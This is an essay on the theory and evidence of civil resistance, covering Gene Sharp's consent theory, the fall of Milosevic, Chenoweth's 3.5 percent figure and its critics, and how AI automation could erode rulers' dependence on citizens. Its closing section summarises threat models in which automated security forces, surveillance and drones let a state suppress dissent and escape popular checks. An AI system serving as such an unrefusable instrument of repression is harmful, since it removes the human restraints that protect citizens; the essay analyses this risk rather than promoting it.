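# Civil resistance when institutions run on AI: what mass non-cooperation could still achieve

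## How civil resistance is meant to work

Civil resistance, also called nonviolent resistance, is organised political struggle by unarmed people, who use protest, refusal and disruption against a government, an occupier or a firm. Indians used it against British rule, Black Americans against segregation, and Egyptians in 2011 against Hosni Mubarak, who left office after 18 days of mass demonstrations. The theory that most organisers learn comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp (1928–2018). He held that a ruler has power only because soldiers, officials, journalists, business people and workers carry out orders, and falls when enough of them stop.

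Sharp developed his theory that power rests on cooperation when nearly all of that work needed people. AI systems now do some of it and may come to do much more. What civil resistance could still achieve then depends largely on whether the theory requires the ruler to need the people who are refusing, or only some people somewhere in the state. Organisers seldom have to think about this distinction.

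### Where the theory comes from

In the mid-sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant depends on his subjects to watch and act for him, so they can defeat him without fighting, by refusing to serve. Mohandas Gandhi turned this idea into a practical method, first in South Africa and then in India. He planned refusal in stages of increasing risk to those taking part, and in May 1920 he announced four: Indians would give up honorary titles, then leave government jobs, then leave the police and the army, and finally stop paying taxes. The last two stages would also have hurt the British most. Gandhi called the withdrawal of police and soldiers "a distant goal" and the tax refusal "still more remote", according to extracts from Gene Sharp's main book on the Albert Einstein Institution's website.

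Sharp spent the late 1950s and much of the 1960s collecting historical cases, and published *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (902 pages) in 1973. He admired Gandhi as a strategist but left the ethics aside, and argued for nonviolent struggle on the grounds that it works.

The argument starts from the ruler's body. In a 1980 book, excerpts of which the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) has published, he observed that a ruler has in his own person no more power than any other human being. The rest must come from society, and an opponent can therefore find out where. Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, a short version of the 1973 book that Jaime González Bernal first prepared in Spanish in Mexico, names six sources:

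- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command;
- human resources, the number of people who obey and assist;
- skills and knowledge, and how well they match what the ruler needs;
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith;
- material resources, including money, property, transport and communications;
- sanctions, the punishments the ruler can inflict.

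All six sources of power depend on obedience. Even punishment does, since somebody has to make the arrest and guard the cell. People obey out of habit, fear, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference or lack of confidence in themselves, usually for several of these reasons at once. Sharp insisted that a threat produces obedience only when the threatened person decides to avoid the penalty. For example, a ruler can shoot men who refuse to dig a ditch, but that doesn't get the ditch dug. Sharp's term "consent" therefore covers many people who detest the government but comply because the consequences of refusing would be too severe.

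The example assumes that nobody else will dig, and Sharp's theory includes a similar condition. He held that refusal matters politically in proportion to how many people disobey and how far the ruler depends on them. Dependence here means what the ruler loses when a group withdraws, even after using every available substitute, including recruits, foreign suppliers, savings and equipment. Because dependence matters as well as numbers, there is reason to be careful with the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's well-known observation that almost no campaign in the historical data failed after 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. Small groups can also have a disproportionate effect. When Wolfgang Kapp seized the government in Berlin in March 1920, there was a general strike, bankers would not honour his cheques without a lawful official's signature, and typists refused to type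 his proclamations. His coup collapsed within four days.

Sharp also described a complete withdrawal of cooperation in *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, from the Satyagraha Foundation. The factories, transport systems, government offices and military equipment would all be intact and in working order, but the ruler would be just another man because the people who ran them for him had stopped doing so.

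### The methods

Sharp catalogued 198 methods and sorted them into three classes. One class, protest and persuasion, contains 54 methods, such as marches, petitions and vigils. These mainly symbolic acts show that people object and roughly how many, and they make the strongest impression where open dissent is rare.

Non-cooperation means withholding something a ruler or firm needs, such as work, money, purchases or obedience. It includes strikes, boycotts and tax refusal, as well as officials stalling and citizens staying at home. Intervention is more direct, as when resisters occupy a building, block a road or set up a parallel government.

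According to the Albert Einstein Institution's extracts, non-cooperation usually needs more people than protest or intervention and has to last longer, but it takes less daring, because people find it easier not to do what a ruler has ordered than to do what he has forbidden. In 1930, Gandhi estimated that a boycott of foreign cloth would need the cooperation of three hundred million people, whereas ten thousand defiant men and women would be enough for civil disobedience.

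Non-cooperation is also the class of methods that would weaken most if opponents came to depend less on the people resisting. A march can persuade people who don't need the marchers' labour, but a strike puts economic pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers' work. Otherwise, it has roughly the effect of a march. Sharp counted 61 of his 198 methods as directly economic, so a loss of dependence could affect nearly a third of them.

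### Pillars of support

Sharp wrote mostly about rulers and subjects. Robert Helvey, a retired American army colonel, identified for organisers the institutions that keep a government running from day to day. In *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004) he called these its "pillars of support": the police, army, courts, civil service, media, business, schools and churches. The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, quotes his comparison of a government to a building, which collapses when enough of its supports give way.

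People usually deal with a government as judges, train drivers or tax inspectors rather than as isolated individuals, and they can refuse to cooperate in those roles, often together. A member of a pillar defects by disobeying orders, stalling or changing sides. A training manual that Ivan Marovic and other veterans of the Serbian student movement helped to write lists things rulers cannot do by themselves, including collecting taxes, running the trains on time, printing money and milking a cow.

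Trainers often draw each pillar as a set of rings and advise campaigners to start with the people at the edge. In the army, the officer corps might be at the centre and the conscripts at the edge. Trainers also advise winning over the people in a pillar rather than attacking them, because police officers under attack from a crowd have good reason to unite behind the government.

### Serbia, October 2000

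The fall of Slobodan Milosevic is the case that trainers teach most often, and it shows each link in the chain. Milosevic had dominated Serbia since the late 1980s and was president of Yugoslavia, by then a federation of Serbia and Montenegro. The student movement Otpor ("Resistance") had studied earlier defeats. In March 1991 protesters had answered tear gas and water cannon with violence, and by the end of the day army tanks were patrolling Belgrade. The protests of 1996–97 had simply run down. Otpor drew two conclusions, according to Binnendijk and Marovic (2006), in *Power and persuasion*. It had to bring at least a million people into Belgrade quickly, and it had to make sure that the security forces would not obey an order to shoot. (Marovic was a prominent figure in that movement, so this is partly a participant's account.)

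After Milosevic falsified the result of the presidential election of 24 September, which Vojislav Kostunica had won, strikes and blockades spread, some called by the opposition but more of them spontaneous. The most damaging strike was at the Kolubara mines, which supplied coal for electricity. RFE/RL reported power cuts in four cities and a threat of emergency measures from the army's chief of staff, General Nebojsa Pavkovic. Pavkovic then went to the mine in the middle of the night and pleaded in vain with the strikers to go back to work (Crawshaw 2000, *Miners take Milosevic to the edge of meltdown*). He commanded the armed forces, but, as in Sharp's example of the ditch, occupying the mine would not in itself have produced any coal.

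Contact with the men who might be ordered to shoot protesters had begun much earlier. Yugoslavia had conscription, so most soldiers were young men who still talked to their families and friends. Milosevic had favoured the interior police over the army, and soldiers resented it. Otpor expected him to portray the protesters as mercenaries working for NATO, which had bombed the country in 1999, so it publicly condemned the bombing and invited army reservists who had fought in the war to speak at its rallies. Two retired generals were among the opposition coalition's leaders. But the opposition never established contact with the serving generals, and nobody promised that the army would not intervene.

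Some information still leaked privately. In the Wilson Center's *The October 5th Mass March on Belgrade*, an opposition mayor recalls that one of Pavkovic's closest colleagues phoned him minutes before military police surrounded his house, giving him time to escape. News also reached soldiers. In Waging Nonviolence's *Trapped inside the military the day Milosevic fell* (2013), a conscript stationed in the bush describes a dozen soldiers around a tiny radio learning of the miners' strike and the opposition's ultimatum.

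The police were harder to win over. The Humanitarian Law Center's *Police Crackdown on Otpor* (2013) records officers beating activists over posters, stickers and T-shirts. Yet StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2000) reports that riot police facing the strike at Kolubara chose not to break it by force. *Ten days that shook Serbia*, in the left-wing magazine International Viewpoint, describes police and strikers fraternising there on 4 October. A Belgrade daily, cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Milosevic digs in as strikes build*, reported that the head of a special police unit had lost his post in the capital for refusing to deal harshly with demonstrators. If that is right, at least one unit commander was reluctant to crack down before the great crowd assembled.

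The opposition gave Milosevic until 3 p.m. on 5 October to accept defeat and called its supporters to the federal parliament. One Serbian weekly counted about 800,000 of them, while StrategyPage gave a range of 100,000 to 300,000 for Belgrade. The gap is wide enough to affect calculations based on the case. By any of these estimates, the crowd was too large to disperse without great violence, and the organisers had counted on this. If there was a massacre, they hoped it would lead to what Sharp called "political jiu-jitsu" and others call backfire, in which the ruler loses support because the public, or his own agents, find the repression unjust.

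Tear gas failed to stop the protesters, and what happened next is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Binnendijk and Marovic write only that police "allegedly" received instructions to fire into the crowd. DW, the German broadcaster, states that Milosevic ordered the police to shoot and the army to attack from the air, and that generals and police officers refused. USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, also reports that key police and army units refused to fire. Protesters took the parliament and the state television station. Milosevic conceded defeat the next day, and Kostunica took office on 7 October.

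Their reasons for refusing are harder to establish than the refusal itself. Some had relatives in the crowd or shared its politics, and others could see who was going to win. Some officers may also have held their fire partly because they expected the other side to return it, a possibility that trainers mention less often. Velimir Ilic, the mayor of Cacak, had come to Belgrade at the head of about 1,000 armed men, disaffected soldiers and police with experience of the Yugoslav wars. Sharp warned that mutineers who use their weapons tend to drive wavering troops back to the ruler, and he thought this had happened in Russia in 1905. It did not happen in Belgrade. The army shifted its support but stayed mostly intact. The Independent reported that Pavkovic was still chief of staff after Kostunica had become president, while Kostunica's allies pressed to replace him.

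### Four routes to success

Sharp distinguished four ways civil resistance can succeed. Three appear in his 1973 book, and he later added the fourth, disintegration. They differ in how much they rely on the opponent needing people's cooperation.

| Route | What happens | Must the ruler need the resisters? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | The opponents come to share the resisters' aims | No, but they must be capable of sympathy with them |
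| Accommodation | The opponents keep their views and concede because it is the better bargain | Sometimes: yes if they fear economic loss, no if they fear dissent in their own camp or want rid of a nuisance |
| Nonviolent coercion | The opponents remain in office but can no longer impose their will | Often; in other cases they must need their own police and soldiers |
| Disintegration | The regime comes apart until no body remains that could even surrender | As for coercion, and to a greater degree |

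Of the four routes, conversion would survive best if rulers stopped needing people, but it is also the rarest. It works through argument, emotion and the sight of people suffering for a cause, and it gets harder as the social distance between the two sides grows. Accommodation happens when a government calculates that it is better off settling, and its reasons may have nothing to do with the resisters' labour. For instance, it may prefer to yield a little before people discover how much power they have.

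Sharp used "coercion" for three different situations. In the first, defiance grows beyond what the police can suppress. This depends on how many people the ruler's forces can control, and he need not want anything from the crowd except that it go home. In the second, the economy and the administration stop working until he meets the demands, which requires that he need the resisters themselves. In the third, the police and soldiers stop applying repression. Here the ruler needs the police and soldiers, and the resisters have to persuade them. The miners at Kolubara applied the second kind of pressure. The crowd on 5 October drew its strength from its size and from the men who would not fire on it, and very little from any work its members did for the state.

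Sharp's list of conditions that favour coercion and disintegration includes large numbers, skill, staying power, and opponents who depend on the resisters for their sources of power. He also allowed for opponents who depend on sympathetic third parties for services or supplies, in which case resisters could apply pressure indirectly through those parties.

### The structural objection

Critics have long thought that Sharp makes refusal sound too easy. Brian Martin, an Australian scholar largely sympathetic to Sharp, set out the main objection in a review essay, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989). He argues that the division into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism, bureaucracy and patriarchy, which are patterns of interaction so regular that they persist whatever any individual decides. In his example, factory employees could in principle walk out and start production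 somewhere else. In practice, the police would evict them if they set up on someone else's property, and the old company would usually have little trouble finding new workers. In a bureaucracy, almost everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is unclear who the ruler is and from whom people would withdraw consent. Many people also hesitate to bring down a system that oppresses them because they gain something from it, such as wages.

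McGuinness (1993), in an article also titled *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, argued that in several important respects men's power over women does not rest on consent, and that a theory about withdrawing consent therefore explains it poorly.

Martin added technology to the list, because what people can refuse depends partly on the equipment around them. A community that can feed and shelter itself can better hold out against an aggressor, and telephones help a resistance more than television, which carries messages in only one direction. He also pointed to Iran, where largely nonviolent methods brought down the Shah in 1979 but a centralised, repressive state soon followed, partly because the new rulers could use the old bureaucracy and armed forces.

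Martin answered much of this criticism himself. He conceded that Sharp's six sources of power can accommodate most of what it raises, with technology under material resources, and bureaucracy and patriarchy under human resources "with a bit of stretching". He also noted that experienced organisers usually know the local structures well, even if they have read no social theory, and that structural accounts, though deep, give people much less practical guidance than Sharp's does. Sharp's own text also supports his case, because it treats refusal as collective rather than as a private act of will. He wrote that the ability to control rulers depends on the strength of independent bodies such as unions, churches and business organisations, through which people can refuse together. Helvey's pillars develop the same idea.

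This is a fair answer to the complaint that Sharp ignores institutions. It explains less about the factory example, where all the workers refused to work and held firm, yet the owner lost very little because replacements were waiting at the gate. The theory can describe that outcome as a case of low dependence, but it doesn't explain what makes dependence high or low.

Koen Koch had objected more bluntly in 1984 that, as states form, so many sources of power accumulate within the state apparatus that losing popular support would hardly affect the ruler. Martin replied that Koch had misread the theory by applying it only to people outside the state. To stay in power, a ruler also needs the consent of state functionaries, including police and soldiers. Martin's reply is sound as long as the state apparatus consists mainly of people who can refuse.

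## What past campaigns show and what the 3.5 percent figure means

Sharp and his followers argued from cases, and sceptics could answer with other cases. Erica Chenoweth was one of those sceptics in 2006, while finishing a doctorate on terrorism. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth went to a workshop on civil resistance and heard about Serbia, Poland and the Philippines, but kept thinking of counterexamples such as Hungary in 1956, Burma in 1988 and Tiananmen Square. Maria Stephan, another political scientist at the workshop, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question. The two had a rough plan within a day and a dataset two years later.

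### How the data work

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones had succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Nearly all were maximalist, meaning they sought to remove a national government, expel an occupier or secede. The American civil rights movement is therefore missing, and the percentages don't apply directly to campaigns for reform or against a company.

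Stephan and Chenoweth analysed whole campaigns rather than single protests. A campaign can last days or years, but it needs a recognisable leadership and a political objective. They recorded each campaign once, under its country and peak year. The peak year was the one in which the most people took part or, where no membership figures survived, the year the campaign ended.

A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won significant concessions, such as limited autonomy, counted as a limited success. All others counted as failures, including those still going on in 2006. In their 2011 book, the two authors shortened the period to one year from the campaign's peak. Under that rule, India's independence movement was only a partial success, because the British took longer than a year to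 leave.

The two kinds of campaign came from different sources. For armed conflicts, the authors relied mainly on an existing database that required 1,000 battle deaths. For nonviolent campaigns they searched histories and bibliographies, then asked specialists what was missing. A movement that the police broke up in its first week could easily escape both the histories and the specialists, and the authors called this the study's major limitation. (An armed revolt that the army crushed in a week would also be missing, for want of enough deaths.)

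### How much defections mattered

Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Individual desertions and refusals by civil servants did not count. Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns with complete data, they report that defections made success forty-six times more likely.

The figure of 46 is a relative risk ratio, which multiplies the ratio between a campaign's chance of success and its chance of failure. Suppose, leaving limited successes aside, that a campaign without defections would succeed one time in three, a ratio of 1 to 2. Multiplying by 46 gives 23 to 1, or a chance of about 96 percent. The chance of success has roughly tripled, which is a large increase but not a 46-fold one.

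It is unclear how much of this difference the defections caused. The data record whether forces defected at any point up to the end of a campaign, but not when. Soldiers who changed sides at the very end, because the ruler had clearly lost, count the same as soldiers whose refusal brought him down. The authors say that their design cannot establish causes.

Large-scale defections by security forces occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilian officials sometimes shifted their loyalty instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. This fits Helvey's view that the police and army are only two of several pillars.

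In the data, repression backfires less than the theory predicts. When regimes cracked down, the ratio of successes to failures was about six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones. But repression had no statistically detectable effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded, so their advantage over violent campaigns does not show that repression helped them.

### What the 3.5 percent figure counts

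In 1995 the political scientist Mark Lichbach suggested that five percent of a population could topple a government. Chenoweth tested the idea on the campaign data and announced in a 2013 talk that no campaign in the data had failed if it had participation above 3.5 percent of the population.

The percentage is the number of people observed taking part in a campaign's largest single event, usually a demonstration, divided by the whole population, including children. As the Commons Library explains, the count is not cumulative, so in a country of 50 million, one march of 1.75 million reaches the threshold, but ten marches of 200,000 do not.

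Crowd estimates are rough, and the error can be larger than the 3.5 percent threshold. Serbia without Kosovo had about 7.5 million people in 2000, so 3.5 percent was roughly 260,000. The Serbian weekly's estimate of 800,000 people in Belgrade on 5 October is nearly 11 percent of the population, while the lowest of the other estimates, 100,000, is 1.3 percent.

The count also misses much of what Sharp meant by non-cooperation, such as staying at home or working slowly, because observers can't count it from the street. The Kolubara miners' strike cut off coal to the power stations, but the miners would have added almost nothing to the percentage. Although Chenoweth's definition allows for mass non-cooperation as a peak event, in practice the figure mostly measures demonstrators.

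Few campaigns have been this large. The successes Chenoweth cites include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution, Estonia's Singing Revolution, the fall of communism in Albania, Georgia's Rose Revolution, Lebanon's Cedar Revolution, and the later uprisings in Egypt (2012–13) and Sudan. Even two or three times as many cases would be a small sample for deriving a law.

If campaigns above the threshold fail with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent campaigns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* compatible with no failures at the usual 95 percent level, which is close to 3/*n* for reasonably large *n*. The last column of the table gives the corresponding upper limit if two campaigns failed.

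| Campaigns above the threshold | 3/*n* | Exact limit, no failures | Exact limit, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 51% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 28% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% | 20% |

So twenty successes in a row would still be compatible with a true failure rate of one in seven. The true rate could be even higher, because the formula assumes that the campaigns were independent. Three of the seven named above were part of the same collapse of Soviet and communist power around 1990, when success in one country encouraged people in the next.

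The sample does support the weaker claim that very large campaigns have clearly done better than most. If they had only the average 53 percent chance of success, ten successes in a row would happen less than once in 500 tries. But the sample is too small to show that very large campaigns almost never fail, or that anything special happens at 3.5 percent rather than at 2 or 5.

### Whether crowds weaken rulers or weak rulers draw crowds

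The Commons Library gives three reasons why such a large crowd might bring change. It disrupts the economy and public life, it shows and builds wider sympathy, and it leads members of the elite to defect by convincing them that the movement has reached critical mass. In all three explanations, the crowd causes the ruler's weakness.

A ruler's weakness can also be what draws the crowd. Most people would rather not march against a government that will survive to punish them. Once a ruler looks likely to fall, marching becomes safer and more attractive, so the crowd grows. The crowd's peak size would then predict the fall very well without having caused it.

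Chenoweth describes something close to this in an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (Krugman, 2025). The example is eastern Europe in 1989, where a full square showed everyone at once that a supposedly invincible government was fragile. People who had kept quiet then joined in, and within days the regime was gone. In that account, the crowd is partly a cause of the collapse, because it reveals to everyone a weakness that already existed.

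Serbia shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a crowd's size from the ruler's existing weakness. By the time the large crowd reached Belgrade, Milosevic had already lost an election, the miners had stopped cooperating, and at least one police commander reportedly had too. An observer who knew only the crowd's size would also credit it with the effects of these earlier losses. To isolate the crowd's effect, a researcher would need something that changed turnout but was unrelated to the ruler's strength, such as the weather. This is hard because national uprisings are so rare.

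In the same interview, Chenoweth describes South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Trade unions called people to parliament during the night and by morning could credibly threaten a general strike. Chenoweth thinks this was enough to convince the generals and the president's circle that the plan would not work. Parliament also voted against the decree that night, so the strike threat was only one of several pressures. The unions' threat depended more on the work their members could withhold than on how many people they could fit outside parliament.

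### Chenoweth's own cautions

Chenoweth has been more careful with the figure than many who quote it. Chenoweth's 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a descriptive statistic about past movements and a rule of thumb. Organisation, momentum and strategic leadership probably matter as much as size, and often come before it. The paper also reports that most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 percent, so the threshold is not necessary for success. The failure of Bahrain's movement, with over 6 percent, suggests that it is not sufficient either. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that had built its strategy partly on the rule, lists a second failure, Brunei in 1962, with about 4 percent.

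The rule also may not hold for movements that deliberately aim for 3.5 percent. Nobody in the original campaigns knew about it. They reached that level as a by-product of organising, which often meant years of recruiting, training and negotiating between groups that disliked each other. A movement that fills the streets through social media may match the number without that organising, and Chenoweth says no one knows whether the rule will hold in such cases. In 2025, American opponents of Donald Trump made 3.5 percent, or about 12 million people, an explicit target. Their October marches drew nearly seven million, or about 2 percent.

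### Disputes over the data

Critics have focused more on the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns than on the threshold, and particularly on failed campaigns missing from the data. Fabrice Lehoucq (2015) found 13 South American campaigns that should have been in the dataset but were not. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those (27 percent) had succeeded. Alexei Anisin (2020) argued that the data also omit many successful violent revolutions. Both omissions would make nonviolent campaigns look more successful, relative to violent ones, than they were.

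In a 2016 reply, Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing, as is common in the first version of a dataset, but noted that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for inclusion. Chenoweth and Stephan had also tested the effect of missing cases in their book by counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones. Even then, violent campaigns did not have a higher success rate. However, the test compared only raw success rates and did not adjust for other differences between the campaigns.

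In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the book's eight main regressions, which estimate the effect of nonviolence while holding other factors constant, and reproduced the numbers. But in three of the eight, the advantage of nonviolence was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The book had marked these three results as highly significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when tested together.

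He then took the most comprehensive model that still showed an effect, which covered only the 134 campaigns with complete data. To simulate overlooked failures, he used 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that the model had dropped for missing data, and filled the gaps with statistical estimates. He added between one and five of these campaigns at random, repeating this 10,000 times for each number. Adding one was usually enough to make the result statistically insignificant, even at the lenient 10 percent level.

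This is less damaging to Chenoweth and Stephan's finding than it sounds, because the result was already close to the threshold for statistical significance and one extra campaign among 134 moves the estimate only slightly. The model also holds the number of participants constant, although attracting participants is the main way nonviolence is supposed to work, so it may remove part of the effect it is meant to measure. When Dworschak left participation out, nonviolence's advantage grew and withstood the addition of more failed campaigns, though omitted factors could still explain it. He writes that the results may at most indicate no difference between violence and nonviolence, and he does not argue that violence works better.

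The criticism weakens the 53 percent figure more than the 3.5 percent threshold, because historians can overlook a small movement that failed but are unlikely to overlook one that drew one person in thirty. The threshold's problems are that it rests on a small sample and that it is unclear whether high participation leads to success or likely success attracts participants. A more complete list of small failures would not solve either problem.

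### Why campaigns have been losing since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34 percent of the time since 2010, as Harvard Magazine reported in 2025. Chenoweth first suspected a statistical effect, because there have been more campaigns in the past 25 years than in the previous hundred. But armed campaigns have become rarer and are also failing more often. Chenoweth added in a talk at Columbia University that reform movements are winning fewer concessions too (Chenoweth 2025, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*).

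Part of the fall may come from how campaigns are counted. The 2008 study counted unfinished campaigns as failures, and if later versions do the same, recent success rates will look lower than they eventually turn out to be. But this is unlikely to explain a drop of this size over fifteen years, and Chenoweth thinks the main reason is that governments have learned how to counter these campaigns.

Rulers have learned, above all, to prevent defections. Instructors now warn police and army recruits that protesters will try to put carnations in their gun barrels and are agents of foreign enemies. Rulers pay off their inner circle in advance and purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt. They divide the security forces into separate bodies, so that a defection in one need not spread to the rest, and give the worst work to men in plain clothes. Some bring in foreign forces, and Harvard Magazine's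 examples include Saudi troops in Bahrain and Russian troops in Kazakhstan. Officers who waver risk prison, and in some countries execution.

Governments have also learned to avoid the kind of public massacre that turns people against them. They arrest organisers whom the public will find easy to dislike, on charges such as terrorism or treason. They encourage quarrels inside movements and between social groups, and buy or close news outlets. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, Chenoweth says, the authorities cut off the internet to stop people organising, restored it when there was news of an atrocity against an activist, and cut it off again once the news had frightened people.

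Movements have themselves contributed to the decline. Many rely on street protest alone, and Chenoweth argues that demonstrations convey less urgency now that digital tools make it easy to gather thousands of people. In 1989, filling a square took months of dangerous organising, so an official could reasonably treat the crowd as a warning about what would happen next, but a crowd of the same size today may be a much weaker warning.

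In the Columbia talk, Chenoweth suggests that governments use AI mainly to control information, repress selectively, and divide and rule. Chenoweth does not list preventing defections among these main uses. On that account, rulers in 2025 had not replaced the people in the pillars of support with AI, and still kept soldiers loyal through money, indoctrination and fear.

Some recent research is more encouraging for resisters. Harvard Magazine describes work by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking in which pressure on well-chosen members of a regime set off a cascade of defections, even with very few participants. Chenoweth suggests that if security forces won't defect, campaigners should look for other supporters of the regime who might, such as business leaders. On this view, mass participation is one way to cause defections, but a campaign can sometimes cause them without it.

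### Iran, January 2026

The largest recent test of mass protest came in Iran. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes millions of people protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026, in the biggest protests since the 1979 revolution. Street cameras that used AI to detect women without headscarves had not stopped earlier defiance and did not prevent this uprising. The paper attributes the regime's survival to extreme violence.

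Iran has about 92 million people, so the 3.5 percent threshold is roughly 3.2 million. "Millions" of participants could be above or below that, since two million would be 2.2 percent of the population and four million 4.3 percent. The rule also counts only the largest single event, so marches in different cities over a week could draw well over 3.2 million different people in total without meeting the threshold. It is therefore too early to list Iran as another exception to the rule, or to assume that turnout was too low.

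The crowds in Iran faced live ammunition, and foreign Shia militias took part in the repression. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Even a tenth of that would be far above the toll in Dili, East Timor, in 1991, when Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession. A British film-maker recorded the Dili killings, the footage caused outrage abroad, and the massacre became a turning point for the independence movement. Iran's government killed far more people and was still in power afterwards.

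The Iranian state's survival implies that enough armed men obeyed. Some soldiers or policemen may well have refused, but refusals did not spread far enough to stop the state from shooting. It is harder to say why they didn't spread, and two possible explanations have different implications. If Iranian units did most of the killing, the case mainly shows that decades of selection and indoctrination can keep a force obedient even when it is drawn from the country's own people. If the foreign militias were indispensable, it shows a ruler replacing men who might have had relatives in the crowd. The second explanation comes closer to what automation might make possible, although militiamen are still people who can decide to leave.

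### When a crowd produces neither defections nor disruption

The evidence suggests that the 3.5 percent figure is a proxy for disruption and defections, which were harder to measure than the number of demonstrators. When crowds of that size succeeded, it was usually in societies where shops, offices and factories stopped when people left them, and where police officers had relatives among the protesters.

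Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a campaign has a 90 percent chance of success when its crowds cause serious defections or disruption, and a 10 percent chance when they don't. If large crowds have this effect 95 percent of the time, 86 percent of large campaigns will succeed, and crowd size will seem to explain their success. If governments then find ways to carry on, so that large crowds have this effect only 20 percent of the time, the success rate will fall to 26 percent even though the crowds are just as large.

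In nearly all past campaigns, the state relied on people to do its work, and none faced a government that had automated most of its police work, administration and economy. Any claim about such a government therefore rests on an assumption about what automation would do. If its troops could not defect and its revenue did not fall when people stopped work, a crowd of 3.5 percent of the population might still embarrass it, win over foreign opinion or block its roads, but we would have no reason to expect campaigns to succeed as often as they did in the past.

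## How automation changes a ruler's dependence on people

Several writers on AI expect governments to replace many of their soldiers, clerks and taxpayers with machines, and ordinary people to lose their power to resist as a result. Their argument combines a forecast of automation with Sharp's theory that rulers depend on the cooperation of people who could refuse it.

### The argument that people lose their leverage

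Most modern states do a fair amount for their people. Elections explain part of this, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states' reliance on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight wars may explain more. Following the social scientist Charles Tilly, they argue that this reliance pushed governments towards more inclusive institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. It cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order, individually or as a unit. The researchers expect automation to weaken both restraints, and they add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it has any effect. They also expect unions to lose leverage because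 employers could turn to AI workers, and consumers to have less money to withhold in a boycott.

Rulers would have reason to automate because they now keep officers loyal with bribes and purges, which are expensive and don't always work. An AI system would not build a personal following or disobey out of conviction, though Kulveit and colleagues note that this holds only if the ruler can control it. Even governments that don't want to depend less on their citizens might automate their armies and offices to keep up with rivals.

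Redistribution would not restore the leverage people lose to automation. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would need the state more than it needed them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the government economic leverage over its citizens. A strike normally threatens the government's income, but this government could respond by cutting off the strikers' payments.

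Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies have two incentives to care about ordinary people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. If AI brings in the money, the first incentive disappears. They call the result the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of states that live on oil or minerals and neglect their people. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and still needs some people to manage it. The comparison depends on how oil states have in fact behaved.

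Drago and Laine would conclude that the resource curse is taking hold if taxes on AI companies and their customers reached a share of government revenue similar to oil's, which is about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the share of revenue measures a government's incentives better than its behaviour, since Norway is also their main example of a country that escaped the curse.

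Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt has led some autocrats to share oil wealth, but doubt that the threat would work against a highly automated state. They argue that the ruler would still have an incentive to neglect people and could take back whatever he had conceded. They add that AI would let him detect nearly every serious threat, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. The first two objections apply to any concession an autocrat makes under pressure, with or without AI. The point about drones applies to armed revolt, and a nonviolent campaign doesn't try to defeat the army in battle. Detection is the more serious problem for civil resistance, because a campaign needs time to organise before it is large enough to protect its members.

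*The window for political revolution is closing soon*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, responds to people who expect mass unemployment to force the owners of AI to share their wealth. It argues that employers could dismiss a union that threatened to strike, because production would continue, and that a crowd that shot down one armed drone would face a hundred more. It may then be impossible to overthrow the government, however many people take part. Voting for a guaranteed income would help only while the state remained a democracy, and people could no longer rise up to save that democracy.

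The essay describes revolution partly as a physical contest, in which a crowd rushes a soldier before he can reload. In Belgrade, though, the crowd won largely because armed men did not fire on it. The essay also relies on insiders changing sides as the government weakens. Automation threatens this too, because a drone has none of the reasons a soldier might have to defect, such as relatives in the crowd or a career to protect under the next government.

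*Liberty by Design* applies the same reasoning to everyday misconduct. Institutions often avoid illegal acts because an employee might refuse to carry them out or might tell the public. A fully automated office would lose both safeguards, which operate long before anyone organises a campaign.

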